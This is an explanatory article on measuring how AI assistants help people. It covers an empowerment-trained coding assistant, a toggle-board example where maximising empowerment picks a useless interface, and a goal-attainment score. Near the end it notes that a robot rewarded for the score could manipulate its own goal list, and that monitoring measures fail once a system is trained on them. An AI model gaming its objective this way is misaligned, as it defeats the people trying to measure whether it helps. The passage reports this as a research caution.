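The coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues applies effective empowerment to text. When a programmer writes boilerplate, their next words are easy to predict and so carry little information about the future. The assistant should write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues take a finished program, cut it at a random point and use a language model to estimate the continuation's probability. They then lengthen the continuation as long as its probability stays above 2 to the power −η, where η is a threshold they choose. The assistant learns to suggest exactly this continuation. The justification is that an action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so a predictable action can have little influence.

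The threshold works much like a noise level, because it determines which differences count as choices. With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulations, the assistant learns to stop before the probability of the whole suggestion falls to 80 per cent. With η = 4, used in the study with 18 people, it can continue until the probability falls to 1 in 16, which leaves the programmer fewer choices. Ellis and colleagues chose the higher value because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

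In the main study, this assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters. The baseline, an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time, made about 333, averaging 82 characters. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the baseline's, and they deleted less of the accepted text when it came from the assistant. The study compared one threshold with one baseline, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on η.

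The method assumes that whatever a language model can predict is unimportant to the person. A typing error is very hard to predict, so the method can't distinguish it from a considered decision. The model may also fail to predict an expert's routine choice, in which case the assistant leaves her to type something she finds obvious. The finished programs in the training data came from another language model, so the assistant learned where that model's text is predictable, not where a particular programmer's is.

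### Seven toggles and four goals

Empowerment can fail for reasons unrelated to noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven toggles, which affect none of the person's four possible goals. At each step, the person can flip one toggle or none, which gives eight choices and, over three steps, 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.

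The second interface puts all four goals within the person's reach. They can go to one at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will nevertheless choose the board.

The result holds if we count only final states instead of whole histories. The board has 64 possible final states, because at most three of the seven toggles can have changed, which gives 6 bits. The useful interface has five, one for each goal and one for staying put, which gives 2.32 bits.

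A realistic noise level doesn't change the ranking, because a toggle clicks into place even under an unsteady finger. Slips would have to be frequent to change it. Suppose that on the board the person sometimes makes one of the other seven choices at random instead of the intended one, and that, to favour the useful interface, they never slip there. Over three steps, the board's score falls below the useful interface's 3.70 bits only if the person slips more than 31 per cent of the time. More steps restore the board's lead, because its score grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the useful interface's score grows only with the logarithm of that number. With slips half the time and ten steps, the board scores 5.96 bits and the useful interface 5.36.

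Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this example to make empowerment fail, so they also tested 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a score that increases with the person's chances of attaining the goals. The rankings by the two measures had an average correlation of 0.58 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. Empowerment is therefore a moderately good guide when all the outcomes matter to someone.

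### Scoring the chance of success

Heitzig and Potham's alternative starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal g, the assistant estimates the probability C(g) that the person would attain it if they pursued it. It then combines these into a score that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ determines how much the score favours reliable success over several uncertain chances. With ζ = 2, a goal the person is certain to attain adds 1 to the sum, while two goals that each have a 50 per cent chance together add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The score is minus infinity on the toggle board, because every C(g) is 0, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits with the useful interface, because every C(g) is 1.

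The probability C(g) includes human error. If tremor, slips or poor planning reduce the person's chance of reaching each goal to 90 per cent, the score for the useful interface falls to 1.70 bits with ζ = 2. The assistant still needs a noise level to calculate this probability, but the result depends on it less than empowerment does, because the probability stops rising once the person succeeds almost every time. The table shows a person reaching for a cup, which requires accuracy of 2.5 centimetres, and for a keyhole, which requires half a millimetre. The last column gives the empowerment from choosing any position along a metre of rail.

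| Assumed noise | Reaches the cup | Reaches the keyhole | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 98.8% | 4% | 4.6 bits |
| 1 mm | 100% | 38% | 7.9 bits |
| 0.1 mm | 100% | 100% | 11.2 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the assumed noise falls. The noise level the engineer assumes hardly matters for the cup, but it matters a great deal for the keyhole, as it should, because that task requires a steady hand.

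Measuring goal attainment also reveals faults that leave empowerment unchanged. If a joystick is rewired so that every goal leads to the wrong place, the user's actions have as much influence as before. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, such a change reduces the user's success from 90 per cent to zero, although an observer can infer the user's goal from the outcome just as well as before. The calculation assumes that the user keeps using the joystick in the same way, but someone who noticed the fault might learn to compensate.

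The drawback is that the assistant needs a list of goals and a model of how the person pursues each one. It doesn't have to guess which goal the person has at the moment, so it avoids the mistake that made some of Du and colleagues' goal-inference assistants drop a block on the target. But the score ignores any goal missing from the list, so if the list contains only cups, the watchmaker's fine control is again left out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot rewarded for this score can raise it by manipulating which goals go on its list, and they don't claim that the score is a safe objective on its own.

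The model of the person is harder to check than a noise level. A pointing test can measure tremor, but C(g) describes how well someone would do at goals they may never have pursued. An assistant that overestimates how well a person plans will overestimate their chances of reaching a goal, just as a noiseless model overestimates how precisely they can move their hand.

Once people are using an assistant, their success rate can be measured without such a model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to turn it into a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals. The calculation needs only a log of which goal each person was pursuing, whether they attained it and how many of the listed goals came about. With four goals, one of which comes about each time, a success rate of 90 per cent means the outcomes reveal at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. A success rate of zero still gives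 a lower bound of 0.42 bits, because consistently missing the intended goal also reveals something about it. The success rate itself is therefore the better guide to whether the assistant is helping. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using these logs to monitor an assistant but not to train it, because the measure becomes unreliable once a system is rewarded for scoring well on it.
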